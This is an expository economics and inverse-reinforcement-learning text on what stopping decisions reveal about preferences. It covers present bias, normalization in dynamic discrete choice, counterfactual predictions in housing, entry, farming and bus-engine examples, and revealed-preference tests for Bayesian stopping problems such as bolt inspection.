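An observer can learn nothing about β or δ from a rising probability of stopping. Suppose Dev, Eva and Finn each have two days to pay a parking ticket, and anyone who misses the deadline gets a penalty of 1 on the third day. Paying is more of a nuisance on some days than on others. Each day is good with probability 1/4, middling with probability 1/4 and bad with probability 1/2, and δ = 1 for all three.

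| Person | β | Cost on a good, middling or bad day | Value of waiting on day 1 | Value of waiting on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1 | 0, 0.8 or 2 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Eva (sophisticated) | 0.5 | 0, 0.4 or 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Finn (naive) | 0.5 | 0, 0.4 or 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

All three pay on day 1 only if the day is good, and otherwise pay on day 2 if that day is good or middling. Each therefore has a 25 percent chance of paying on day 1 and, if they haven't paid by then, a 50 percent chance on day 2. Dev waits on a middling first day because paying then is a real nuisance and a better day may come. Eva and Finn find paying half as unpleasant as Dev does, but they wait because they are present-biased.

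Heidhues and Strack prove that for any β, δ and penalty, some payoff distribution makes a sophisticated person behave exactly as observed, as long as the observed completion probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall. They prove nearly the same result for fully naive people, provided δ is below 1 and missing the deadline brings a real penalty. They do not prove it for partially naive people.

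For a sophisticated person, the proof constructs the payoff distribution directly. It puts probability p₁ on a payoff above v₁, probability p_(t+1) − p_t on a payoff of exactly v_t for each date t before the last, and the remaining probability on payoffs at or below v_T. Someone who waits when indifferent will then complete the task with probability p_t on each date t. This construction works only if the completion probabilities never fall over time, since p_(t+1) − p_t cannot be negative.

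The values v_t must also be the true values of waiting under the distribution built from them. With the payoffs placed in this way, the equation for v_t becomes linear, and we can solve for the values one at a time, working backwards from the deadline. If the worst payoff is bad enough, the values come out in the right order. We then set the payoff above v₁ so that the last equation holds.

The proof is less direct for a naive person. It starts with a guess at the values of waiting and constructs a distribution that gives the right completion probabilities for those values. That distribution then implies its own values of waiting. Higher guesses lead to better distributions, which make waiting more valuable to someone who expects to be consistent. A fixed-point theorem for increasing functions therefore guarantees that some guess equals the values it implies.

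That argument would fail for a sophisticated person, who may prefer worse payoffs. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019), gives an example of a strongly present-biased person who benefits from a tax on completing the task. The tax makes their future selves less eager to settle for a poor payoff, which benefits them more than the tax costs them.

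### How the assumed distribution produces an answer

Researchers who estimate present bias from completion dates have to assume a family of payoff distributions. Heidhues and Strack tested how much this choice matters in an example with five dates, uniformly distributed payoffs and a perfectly consistent person, so that β = δ = 1. The true completion probabilities were about 0.26, 0.30, 0.38, 0.50 and 1. They gave the observer these exact probabilities, the true mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and the true δ. The observer then chose the β that minimized the squared error in the probabilities:

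| Assumed distribution | Estimated β if naive | Estimated β if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 0.817 | 0.819 |
| Logistic | 0.757 | 0.761 |
| Laplace | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| Extreme value | 0.564 | 0.570 |

Every wrong family of distributions makes a time-consistent person look present-biased. Choosing β by maximum likelihood gives similar results, with a lowest estimate of 0.562. The 2019 version, which did not include the Laplace distribution, reported a range of 0.561 to 0.819. The observer would have little warning of the error, because the best-fitting normal model has a total squared error of only 0.002. More dates don't necessarily help. In a variant where the person is naive and the true β is 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from 0.9 as the number of dates grows.

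Knowing the right family of cost distributions may not be enough in practice. In another example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and both have log-normally distributed costs. One is time-consistent and the other has β = 0.8, and their cost distributions have different parameters. Their daily probabilities of paying never differ by more than half a percentage point, and both are about 73 percent on the last day.

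Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs is not enough either. If β = δ = 1, adding a constant to every payoff and to the penalty, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes no decision. So if the observer does not know the penalty, a time-consistent person whose payoffs have any given mean and positive variance could produce any rising sequence of completion probabilities. Evidence of present bias would have to come from other features of the payoff distribution, such as its skewness.

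These results are compatible with the formula that recovered β and δ from the weights on future dates, because the assumptions differ. Daljord and colleagues assume logistic noise, while Heidhues and Strack study the case where the observer does not know the shape of the distribution and sees nothing about the person's situation except the date.

### Asking what it is worth to continue

Heidhues and Strack suggest also collecting data on how much people would pay to continue or to be rid of the task. For tax returns, the observer could ask on each date how much a person would pay to have someone else file the return immediately and without any trouble. If the sums are small enough for the person's utility to be linear in money, the answer reveals v_t.

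These values help separate the two reasons for delay because the value of waiting falls at different rates as fewer days remain. It falls quickly for someone waiting for a better day, who needs payoffs that vary a lot, and more slowly for someone who waits because they are present-biased.

The exact test of a proposed β and δ uses the average payoff between successive values of waiting. The completion probabilities show how much of the payoff distribution lies between v_(t+1) and v_t, and the equation for the value of waiting then determines the average payoff in that interval. The proposed β and δ fail if this average lies outside the interval. For a sophisticated person, a similar condition on the payoffs above v₂ completes the test, and any β and δ that pass it fit the data.

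Data from only a few dates rule out very little. Suppose an observer learns that Dev values waiting at −0.7 on day 1 and −1 on day 2, but does not know how bad the penalty is. Even if the observer knows that δ = 1, every β from 0.48 to 1 fits. In Heidhues and Strack's example with uniform payoffs, an observer who knows δ can only place β between 0.82 and 1.28 with five dates, but can place it within a narrow range with 20. If the observer does not know δ, even 20 dates cannot rule out a β of 0.84 for a person who is perfectly consistent.

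Willingness to pay for commitment can also reveal present bias, since a consistent person has no reason to restrict their own future choices. But an observer who offers people an earlier deadline may learn nothing from a refusal. When payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, even a sophisticated present-biased person always prefers the later deadline, because waiting is worth more when more days remain.

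The offer is more informative if the task becomes harder over time. Heidhues and Strack describe a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 who must do a task that costs 0.9 on day 1, 1 on day 2 and 1.5 on day 3. If the deadline is day 2, the person waits on day 1 and does the task on day 2, at a cost that feels like 0.5 on day 1. If the deadline is day 3, they will put the task off again on day 2, and the cost feels like 0.75 on day 1, so they would pay that day for the earlier deadline.

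## Which predictions survive when the objective is not recovered?

An observer who can't separate patience from payoffs may still predict what someone will do next. For example, a government that plans to pay people for selling their houses wants to know how many more will sell, and may not care whether owners hold on because they like their homes or because they hope for a better price. The missing objective matters only if the objectives that fit past behaviour give different predictions. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, makes this a general test. Data can determine a prediction only if all equivalent objectives give the same one. If they don't, any single answer comes from the normalization.

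### Changes that need only the waiting gain

Suppose choices are noisy and the observer knows the waiting gain h, the discount factor γ, the transition law P and the noise scale λ. The option value then satisfies

W = λ log(1 + exp((h + γPW)/λ)),

and the stopping probability is p = exp(−W/λ). As with an exact rule, only h matters, so the observer can predict behaviour after a change if they can calculate the new h.

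If the change adds known amounts Δg and ΔG to the rewards, the new waiting gain is

h + Δg + γPΔG − ΔG.

The split between g and G doesn't matter, because the observer knows every term. Multiplying both rewards by a number α doesn't matter either, because it changes the waiting gain from h to αh. Norets and Tang prove that an observer can set one action's payoffs to any values without affecting the predictions for these two kinds of change.

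A percentage change in only one reward is different. Raising G by 10 percent adds 0.1(γPG − G) to h, which the observer can't calculate without knowing G. The same problem arises if the transition law changes to P′ or the discount factor to γ′:

- new transition law: h + γ(P′ − P)G
- new discount factor: h + (γ′ − γ)PG

Taking away an option is easier to handle. If a new rule forbids stopping in some states, W = h + γPW in those states, and G again drops out. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show the same for restricted choices in general decision problems. The effect of a new deadline depends on what happens when it arrives. If the person must then stop and take G, the option value on that date is zero and the observer can work backwards from there. If the offer lapses and the person gets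 nothing more, their last decision depends on g − G, which cannot be recovered from h.

### A house in two markets

Suppose a homeowner sells with probability 0.2 a month when the market is weak and 0.5 when it is strong. Each month the market stays as it is with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the waiting gain is 0.02 in the weak market and −0.71 in the strong one. The true value of selling is 10 in the weak market and 13 in the strong one, and the true value of living in the house is 0.75 a month in the weak market and 0.86 in the strong one.

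One observer normalizes G to zero, so that g = h. Another uses a method from van der Laan and colleagues, who show that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities can serve as a reward. For this owner, that means G = log p and g = log(1 − p). Both observers reproduce the owner's past behaviour exactly. The table gives their predictions for three changes, with the probability of selling in the weak market first and in the strong market second:

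| Change | What the owner does | Prediction with G = 0 | Prediction with G = log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% |
| Bonus of 1 for selling in a weak market | 29%, 48% | 29%, 48% | 29%, 48% |
| Weak markets recover with probability 0.5 a month | 6%, 46% | 30%, 51% | 20%, 50% |
| Discount factor falls to 0.8 | 67%, 86% | 26%, 54% | 20%, 50% |

All three objectives give the same prediction about the bonus. When recovery becomes more likely, the owner waits for the better price, but the observer who set G to zero predicts more sales in the weak market. That observer had to explain frequent sales in strong markets without a higher price, and so inferred that owning a house in a strong market is unpleasant, which makes a quicker recovery a reason to sell sooner.

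The logarithmic reward makes every state worth exactly zero to the owner. Where waiting leads and how much the owner cares about the future therefore make no difference, so the predicted behaviour stays the same when the transition law P or the discount factor γ changes. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that policies' values can be compared correctly using this reward under the original P and γ, but warn that comparisons under others generally need further assumptions.

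*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes setting one option's payoffs to zero as the typical approach, and notes that it is not harmless in dynamic models. Norets and Tang show that an observer who assumes G = 0 will still correctly predict the effect of a new transition law if the true payoff is the same in every state, because (P′ − P)G is then zero. A constant payoff does not guarantee a correct prediction when the discount factor changes. If the house sold for 10 in both markets, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 would still reduce h by 1.

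Rough knowledge of G can also limit a prediction to a range. Suppose the observer knows only that selling is worth between 1 and 4 more in a strong market than in a weak one. If a weak market becomes more likely to recover, the probability of selling in it must then fall to between 3 and 19 percent. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study such ranges because data determine a single answer for only a narrow set of changes.

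An observer who can predict what people will do cannot always predict how much they will benefit. The bonus raises the owner's value by 0.64 in the weak market under all three objectives, because the value of the problem rises by ΔG plus the change in W. But doubling both rewards raises that value by G plus the change in W, so an observer who does not know G can predict the behaviour but not the benefit. Percentage gains are even harder to predict, because they depend on G even when the absolute gain does not. A gain of 0.64 is 40 percent of the owner's value in the weak market if G = 0 and 5 percent if G = 10. Gao compares this to temperature, where warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000 percent in Celsius but only 3.6 percent in Kelvin.

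### Firms that enter and leave a market

Economists face this problem when they study why firms enter and leave markets. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, find that economists cannot use standard data to separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value a firm receives when it leaves. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the effect of almost any change despite such gaps. They simulate a firm to measure how much a wrong normalization distorts the results.

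The firm can return after leaving, so this is not strictly a stopping problem. Demand is high, medium or low, and the observer knows the firm's profits before fixed costs. The true entry cost is 9, the scrap value 10 and the fixed cost 5.5. An observer who sets the scrap value to zero infers an entry cost of −0.5, because a firm that gets nothing for leaving needs another reason to enter. An observer who sets the fixed cost to zero infers an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both sets of values reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly.

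The table shows the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low:

| Change | True costs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry subsidy of 10 percent of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| All demand levels become equally likely each period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

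The true entry cost is 9, so a subsidy of 10 percent of that cost equals a subsidy of 0.9. But an observer who thinks the entry cost is negative treats the percentage subsidy as a tax. An observer who thinks it is 113.5 predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and exit to collect the subsidy. When demand is medium, this observer predicts that an active firm will stay with probability 0.4 percent, but the true probability is 70 percent.

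All the predictions in the last row agree even though the transition law changes, because only the law for demand changes and the unknown costs don't depend on demand. Likewise, in a stopping problem, (P′ − P)G is zero if G depends only on parts of the state whose law stays the same. That condition on G is an assumption and can be wrong. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite evidence from the shipping industry that scrap values vary dramatically between states.

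They also prove that only two kinds of payoff change have predictable effects under every transition law: adding amounts specified in advance, and changing the scale or overall level of all payoffs. The effects of any other change, such as giving one group of people another group's payoffs, are predictable only if the transition law meets certain conditions, which the observer has to check.

### Farmers and a fertilizer tax

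Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalization on real decisions, using records of whether American landowners planted crops each year. Their first model set the switching costs of not planting to zero, as earlier work had. Their second model replaced that assumption with land sale prices, treating the price of a field as the value of owning it. This let them test whether those switching costs were zero, and they rejected that hypothesis.

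The two models differ on whether resting the soil makes planting cheaper. In the first, planting costs an average of $722 an acre if the field had crops the year before and $2,584 if it was rested for a year. In the second, the averages are $1,229 and $1,119, so a year's rest makes planting slightly cheaper.

Both models predict the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57, because this change affects only the part of the payoff that the data identify. Their predictions differ for a policy resembling a fertilizer tax, which raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of a year's rest. The first model predicts 32 percent more cropland and the second 16 percent less. In the first model's estimates, resting a field makes planting more expensive, so the benefit is negative and the tax becomes a subsidy. The second prediction makes more economic sense, but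 it depends on sale prices being a good measure of what land is worth to its owner.

### When the assumed discount factor is wrong

An observer can predict the effect of even a known addition to the rewards only if they have the right discount factor. Suppose a person accepts a standing job offer with a probability of 20 percent a month, and the offer's value permanently rises by 1. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 predicts that the acceptance probability will rise to 26 percent. Assuming γ = 0.5 gives 35 percent, and γ = 0 gives 40 percent. A more patient person has less reason to accept immediately, because the better offer will still be available next month.

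Lau (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, measures this effect in Rust's data on bus engines. Lau re-estimated the model with different monthly discount factors and predicted what would happen if maintenance costs fell by 10 percent:

| Assumed discount factor | Estimated replacement cost | Predicted chance of replacement at the highest mileage | Predicted average gain in value |
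|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.98 | 9.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 7.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 9.64 | 6.4% | 0.93 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 6.0% | 73.09 |

The predicted chance of replacement changes by a little over a third across the whole range, while the predicted gain grows more than 200-fold. Much of that growth occurs because the gain sums savings over an infinite future, and a discount factor near 1 barely shrinks the later ones. Predicting behaviour therefore tolerates more uncertainty about the discount factor than predicting the gain does.

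Economists often check their results by re-estimating a model at two or three nearby discount factors. Lau shows that the estimated replacement cost rises steadily with the discount factor, but predictions at some mileages rise over part of the range and fall over another. Checking only the ends of the range may therefore miss the most extreme prediction. Lau instead searches the whole range for the highest and lowest predictions that satisfy the model's equations. For discount factors from 0.7 to 0.95, the predicted chance of replacement at the highest mileage lies between 7.8 and 11.0 percent.

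Lau also gives a faster method for small changes in the discount factor, which solves a set of linear equations to find the slope of a prediction with respect to that factor. It approximates the replacement probabilities to within half a percent when the discount factor changes by 0.01, but it approximates the gain in value badly when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Using a learned reward in a new setting

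In machine learning, the observer often wants a reward function that a program can use to act on someone's behalf. Suppose a program learns the homeowner's reward with G set to zero and then chooses the best plan without noise. In the original market, it waits when prices are weak and sells when they are strong, which is also the best plan under the owner's true objective. If the weak market becomes permanent, the owner should sell at once for 10, because living in the house forever is worth only 7.5. But under the learned reward, selling is worth nothing and waiting is worth 0.02 a month, so the program never sells.

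Testing in the original market could not have exposed the mistake, because the learned reward and the true one lead to identical behaviour there. A test has to use a setting where the objectives that fit the old behaviour lead to different predictions. Changing how quickly weak markets recover would create such a setting, but adding the bonus for selling would not.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the standard models of behaviour cannot guarantee that a learned reward will have the right optimal policies after an arbitrary change in the transition law or discount factor. Transfer to a new starting state is trivially safe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the guarantee fails even if the new discount factor is very close to the old one.

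The formula for a new discount factor explains this. The change in h is (γ′ − γ)PG, and the old behaviour puts no limit on the size of G. Adding 1,000 to the value of selling the house and 100 to the monthly reward for keeping it would leave the owner's past behaviour unchanged. If γ then fell from 0.9 to 0.89, h would fall by about 10 instead of about 0.1. Norets and Tang show, however, that if the possible payoffs are bounded, a small enough change in the transition law can have only a small effect on behaviour.

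## What can be inferred when the decision maker's evidence is hidden?

In the last few sections, the observer knew which state the decision maker was in. But the inspector who tests samples before passing or rejecting a batch of bolts acts on a belief that the observer can't see. Suppose the observer also doesn't know how reliable the tests are, and sees only the verdict on each batch and, later, whether the batch was faulty.

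The observer needs to know both the decision maker's verdict and the truth. An inspector who passes most batches of bolts may not mind letting faulty ones through, or may mind a great deal but have tests that miss the faults. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, a review of economic research on attention, Caplin (2016) points out that standard choice data conflate utilities and perception in this way. If the observer knows how often the inspector passes good batches and how often faulty ones, they can at least see how well informed the verdicts were.

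### The inspector's problem

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy set out this inverse problem in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems*. The truth x, here whether the batch is good or faulty, stays the same while the inspector works. The inspector starts from a prior probability π₀(x) for each truth, makes noisy observations one at a time, and updates their belief π by Bayes' rule. Each observation has a cost. On stopping, the inspector chooses an action a and pays s(x,a), which depends on both the action and the truth. There is no discounting. In the notation used so far, the state is π, the waiting reward is minus the cost of an observation, and the stopping payoff is

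G(π) = −min_a Σ_x π(x)s(x,a),

because the inspector takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost under their current belief.

The observer needs to watch the inspector in at least two environments, because with only one, some cost of testing can always explain why the inspector stopped at the accuracy they did. For example, the inspector might test bolts for toys in environment 1 and bolts for aircraft in environment 2. The prior, the tests and the cost of testing are the same in both, but mistakes have different costs. The observer knows the prior and p_m(a|x), which is how often the inspector takes action a in environment m when the truth is x.

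Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy suggest several uses for such a method, including interpreting a medical diagnosis program that its users can run but not inspect.

### Two families of inequalities

The first family, called no improving action switches (NIAS), concerns the choice of verdict. For every environment m and every pair of actions a and b,

Σ_x p_m(x|a) [s_m(x,a) − s_m(x,b)] ≤ 0,

where p_m(x|a) is the probability of truth x among the cases in which the inspector chose a. In words, the inspector could not have lowered their average cost by choosing b every time they chose a.

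Suppose half of all batches are faulty and the inspector's verdicts on toy bolts are right 80 percent of the time, whether the batch is good or faulty. Then 20 percent of the batches they pass are faulty, and 20 percent of the batches they reject are good. Let M be the loss from passing a faulty batch and R the loss from rejecting a good one, and let correct verdicts carry no loss. NIAS requires that 0.2M ≤ 0.8R, because otherwise the inspector should have rejected the batches they passed. It also requires that 0.2R ≤ 0.8M, because otherwise they should have passed the batches they rejected. So M is between a quarter of R and four times R. If verdicts on aircraft bolts are right 90 percent of the time, M is between a ninth of R and nine times R for those bolts.

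The second family, no improving attention cycles (NIAC), concerns how much evidence the inspector gathers. Imagine that the inspector tests bolts for environment m in the way they usually test for environment n, and treats the resulting verdict as advice that they can follow or overrule. Their lowest average stopping cost is then

E(m,n) = Σ_a min_b Σ_x π₀(x) p_n(a|x) s_m(x,b).

NIAC requires that, for every cycle of environments m₁, m₂, …, m_k,

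E(m₁,m₁) + E(m₂,m₂) + … + E(m_k,m_k) ≤ E(m₁,m₂) + E(m₂,m₃) + … + E(m_k,m₁).

Moving each testing strategy to the next environment in a cycle cannot lower the total cost of the final decisions. The condition leaves out the cost of testing because the same strategies are used before and after the move, so the total amount of testing is the same.

To apply this to the bolts, suppose both kinds of mistake cost L₁ for toys and L₂ for aircraft. The average costs E(m,n) are:

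| Bolts for | Using the 80% accurate verdicts | Using the 90% accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0.2L₁ | 0.1L₁ |
| Aircraft | 0.2L₂ | 0.1L₂ |

The inspector's strategies give a total expected loss of 0.2L₁ + 0.1L₂, and swapping them would give 0.1L₁ + 0.2L₂. NIAC requires that the swap not reduce the loss, so L₁ ≤ L₂. The observer learns that the loss from a mistake is at least as large for aircraft bolts as for toy bolts, but not how large either loss is or how much they differ.

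With many environments there are a great many cycles. Twenty environments have more than a million subsets of two or more. Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states the condition in an equivalent form that needs only pairs. There must be a number C_m for each environment such that, for every m and n,

E(m,m) + C_m ≤ E(m,n) + C_n.

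C_m is the expected cost of testing in environment m. Twenty environments give 380 comparisons, and the observer can use linear programming to check whether any costs satisfy them all.

### Replacing the evidence with one signal

By the central theorem, the observed verdicts are consistent with optimal stopping if and only if there are costs that satisfy both NIAS and NIAC. The exact meaning of this consistency depends on which alternatives the observer considers. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy credit the theorem to Caplin and Dean, who proved it in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015) for a person who chooses once how much to learn, at a cost, and then acts.

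The theorem can be extended to stopping problems by treating all the sequences of test results that leave the inspector with the same final belief as a single signal. The probability of that signal under truth x is the total probability of those sequences under x. Applying Bayes' rule once to the signal gives the same belief as applying it after every test. The expected cost of testing becomes the cost of the signal source. Choosing a stopping rule is then equivalent to choosing a signal source, which is the problem Caplin and Dean had solved.

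An optimal inspector always satisfies NIAS. They may pass batches at different beliefs, such as a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance of a fault. Passing has the lowest expected cost at each of those beliefs, so it also does at their average. That average is p_m(x|pass), which the observer can calculate.

An optimal inspector also satisfies NIAC. In each environment, their decision cost plus testing cost is no higher than if they tested as they do in another environment. Summing these inequalities around a cycle of environments cancels the testing costs. The resulting inequality compares decisions based on the full test results, whereas E uses only the verdicts. Discarding information can't improve a decision, so using only the verdicts can raise the right-hand side but not lower it. The left-hand side doesn't change, because the inspector's verdict in each environment is already the best action there.

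The converse is harder, because it requires finding a decision maker who would have produced the data. Caplin and Dean treat the verdicts themselves as the signals. For toy bolts, the inspector would receive a single report, "good" or "faulty", which is right 80 percent of the time. An observer who doesn't know the tests can't rule this out. Under NIAS, following the report is then the inspector's best response.

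NIAC guarantees that no other assignment of signal sources to environments would lower the total cost of the decisions. In 1957, the economists Koopmans and Beckmann showed that the best assignment in this kind of problem comes with a set of prices at which the decision maker in each environment would choose the signal source already assigned to it. Those prices are the missing testing costs C_m.

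### Adding the number of tests

The bolts are an example of sequential hypothesis testing, in which the decision maker has to identify the truth, correct answers have no cost and every observation has the same cost. The observer can set the cost of an observation to 1, so that the cost of a mistake is measured in observations. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy assume here that the observer also knows the average number of observations in each environment, and therefore knows the testing costs C_m.

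Suppose the inspector makes 3 observations on average for toy bolts and 6 for aircraft bolts. The two comparisons become

0.2L₁ + 3 ≤ 0.1L₁ + 6 and 0.1L₂ + 6 ≤ 0.2L₂ + 3,

so L₁ ≤ 30 ≤ L₂. Testing as carefully as for aircraft takes three more observations and prevents one mistake in every ten batches, so each mistake prevented costs 30 observations. The inspector pays that price for aircraft but not for toys.

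The observer can also compare the inspector's strategy with one the inspector has never been seen using, such as guessing without any tests, which costs nothing and is wrong half the time. Since the inspector tests toy bolts instead of guessing, 0.2L₁ + 3 ≤ 0.5L₁, so L₁ is at least 10. A third environment could put an upper limit on L₂. If the inspector made 10 observations on average for bolts used in nuclear power stations, and was right 95 percent of the time, then 0.1L₂ + 6 ≤ 0.05L₂ + 10, so L₂ would be at most 80.

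| What the observer uses | Cost of a mistake with toy bolts | Cost of a mistake with aircraft bolts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | at most L₂ | at least L₁ |
| Accuracies and average number of tests | at most 30 | at least 30 |
| The same, and the option of guessing | 10 to 30 | at least 30 |
| The same, and the third environment | 10 to 30 | 30 to 80 |

The option of guessing helps only because the observer knows the testing costs. If they were unknown, the observer could always assume costs low enough to make testing better than guessing. Caplin and Dean prove that, when the cost of information is unknown, three plausible assumptions about it add no restrictions that choices could violate. The assumptions are that better information never costs less, that a person can choose between two sources of information at random for the average of their costs, and that inattention has zero cost.

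The comparisons are more complicated when the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs. Suppose passing a faulty batch of aircraft bolts costs six times as much as rejecting a good one. An inspector who tested these bolts the way they test toy bolts should reject even the batches that came out as "good", because a 20 percent chance of a mistake that costs 6 is worse than an 80 percent chance of one that costs 1. The formula for E therefore includes the option of overruling the verdict. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy simplify their inequalities for hypothesis testing by assuming that the costs are balanced enough for the inspector to follow verdicts reached under any environment's strategy. The 2025 monograph applies the general inequalities, so it does not need this assumption.

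The monograph also gives a formula for what unseen strategies must cost. If L₁ = 20 and L₂ = 40, which fits the data, testing until verdicts are right with probability q must take at least

max{20q − 13, 40q − 30}

observations on average. Otherwise the inspector would have used that strategy for toys or for aircraft. An accuracy of 95 percent, for example, must take at least 8 observations. Caplin and Dean's first construction simply gives every unseen strategy an infinite cost, which explains the data equally well but would be a poor basis for prediction.

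If the observer doesn't know which tests the inspector used but has a list of candidates, the monograph suggests checking each one against the verdicts. For a test that gives one reading per batch, the observer looks for a rule that assigns a verdict to every possible reading and reproduces the observed frequencies. If no such rule exists, the inspector cannot have used that test. Otherwise, the observer can use the test's readings instead of the verdicts in NIAS and NIAC.

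### Search and detection

The same reasoning applies to someone who searches several places for a hidden object until they find it. The searcher has several ways to continue but only one way to stop, so NIAS imposes no restriction. The observer wants to infer the cost of looking in each place, which varies between environments. The chance of finding the object when looking in the right place may differ between places but must be the same in every environment.

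The observer needs the prior probability of each location and the average number of times the searcher looks in each place, given where the object is. They do not need to know the order of the search. Let N_m(a) be the average number of looks in place a in environment m, over all possible locations of the object, and let c_m(a) be the cost of one look there. According to the monograph, the searches are consistent with optimal behaviour, again compared with the strategies seen in other environments, if and only if some costs satisfy

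Σ_a c_m(a)N_m(a) ≤ Σ_a c_m(a)N_n(a)

for every pair of environments, with the cost of looking in the first place set to 1.

For example, suppose someone's keys are in the kitchen with probability 0.8 and otherwise in the garage, and a look in the right place always finds them. On dry days the person starts in the kitchen, so they look there once and in the garage 0.2 times on average. On wet days the person comes in through the garage and starts there, so they look in the garage once and in the kitchen 0.8 times on average. If a look in the kitchen costs 1 and a look in the garage costs c, the dry-day inequality is 1 + 0.2c ≤ 0.8 + c, which gives c ≥ 0.25. The wet-day inequality gives c ≤ 0.25, because starting in the less likely place makes sense only if a look there costs at most a quarter as much as a look in the kitchen.

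The monograph adds a third application, quickest detection. A machine starts to malfunction at an unknown time, which is the hidden truth, and an operator must raise the alarm soon afterwards but preferably not before. If each period of delay costs 1, the observer wants to infer the cost f of a false alarm. Suppose that in one factory the operator is late by 2 periods on average and 10 percent of alarms are false. In another, the operator is late by 4 periods on average and 5 percent are false. The comparison used for the bolts shows that f is at most 40 in the first factory and at least 40 in the second.

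### Costs that fit any verdicts

NIAS and NIAC have a trivial solution in which every action costs the same whatever the truth. No verdict is then better than another and evidence has no value, so both sets of inequalities hold for any data. According to the monograph, the test "loses specificity" when the observer knows neither the stopping costs nor the cost of information. As with an exact stopping rule, an observer who places no limits on the costs can never reject optimal stopping.

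Hypothesis testing avoids this by setting the cost of a correct verdict to zero and requiring mistakes to have a positive cost. The first condition doesn't restrict behaviour. Adding an amount f(x) to the cost of every verdict changes no decision, because the inspector incurs f(x) whatever they decide and however long they test, so f can be chosen to make correct verdicts cost zero. This is another case of potential shaping. The expected value of f under the inspector's belief stays the same on average as evidence arrives, so changing the stopping payoff by that amount requires no change in the waiting reward. The second condition does restrict behaviour, because it assumes that the inspector prefers correct verdicts to mistakes.

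With this restriction, some data fail. An inspector whose verdicts are wrong 60 percent of the time for both good and faulty batches violates NIAS, because reversing every verdict would lower the expected cost of mistakes, whatever positive costs the observer assigns. But if the observer allows the cost of a mistake to differ between the environments and knows only the accuracies, any two accuracies above 50 percent pass, because the observer can assign the larger cost to the environment with the more accurate verdicts. More data fail if the observer also knows the average number of tests. For example, if the inspector averaged 6 observations for toy bolts and 3 for aircraft bolts, with the same accuracies as before, the data would fail because using the aircraft strategy on toy bolts would have been both faster and more accurate.

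Another remedy in the monograph is to require every inequality to hold with a margin ε greater than zero, which excludes the trivial solution. When all costs are unknown, however, the size of ε doesn't matter, because any solution without ties can meet any margin if every cost is multiplied by the same large enough number. The requirement therefore excludes only solutions with ties.

### Compared with which alternatives?

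An optimal inspector does at least as well as they could with any other stopping rule. The observer can't check this, because there are infinitely many rules and they don't know the quality of the tests. The theorem therefore uses a weaker definition of optimality. In each environment, the inspector must choose the best action when they stop and do at least as well as they would with the strategies they used in the other environments. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that this definition also admits strategies that are only close to optimal.

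It can also admit much worse ones. Suppose the inspector ignores the result of every second test. They now make 6 observations for toy bolts and 12 for aircraft bolts, with no gain in accuracy. Both strategies waste half the tests, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The data pass, and the observer concludes that L₁ ≤ 60 ≤ L₂. If a mistake with aircraft bolts actually costs 40, the observer has ruled out the true value.

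The observer's estimated range is guaranteed to contain the true costs only if the inspector is optimal. Adding environments narrows the range and makes failure more likely, but only because it compares more of the inspector's own strategies with one another. The comparison may therefore never reveal a habit that the inspector has in every environment.

### Did the inspector test one bolt at a time?

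The proof replaced a sequence of tests with one signal because we can't tell the two apart from the verdicts alone. An inspector might buy a single test that is right 80 percent of the time for toys, and a more expensive single test that is right 90 percent of the time for aircraft. This leaves the same record as reaching those accuracies by testing bolt after bolt. So even if the data pass NIAS and NIAC, we can't conclude that the decision maker solved a stopping problem.

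The proof also leaves a gap in the other direction, because it gives a signal source and a price for each environment but doesn't construct one series of tests, common to all environments, that would produce those signals at those prices. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, examine when a series of observations can replace a single signal. In their model, evidence arrives continuously, drifting upwards under one hypothesis and downwards under the other, with random noise added. The decision maker chooses when to stop.

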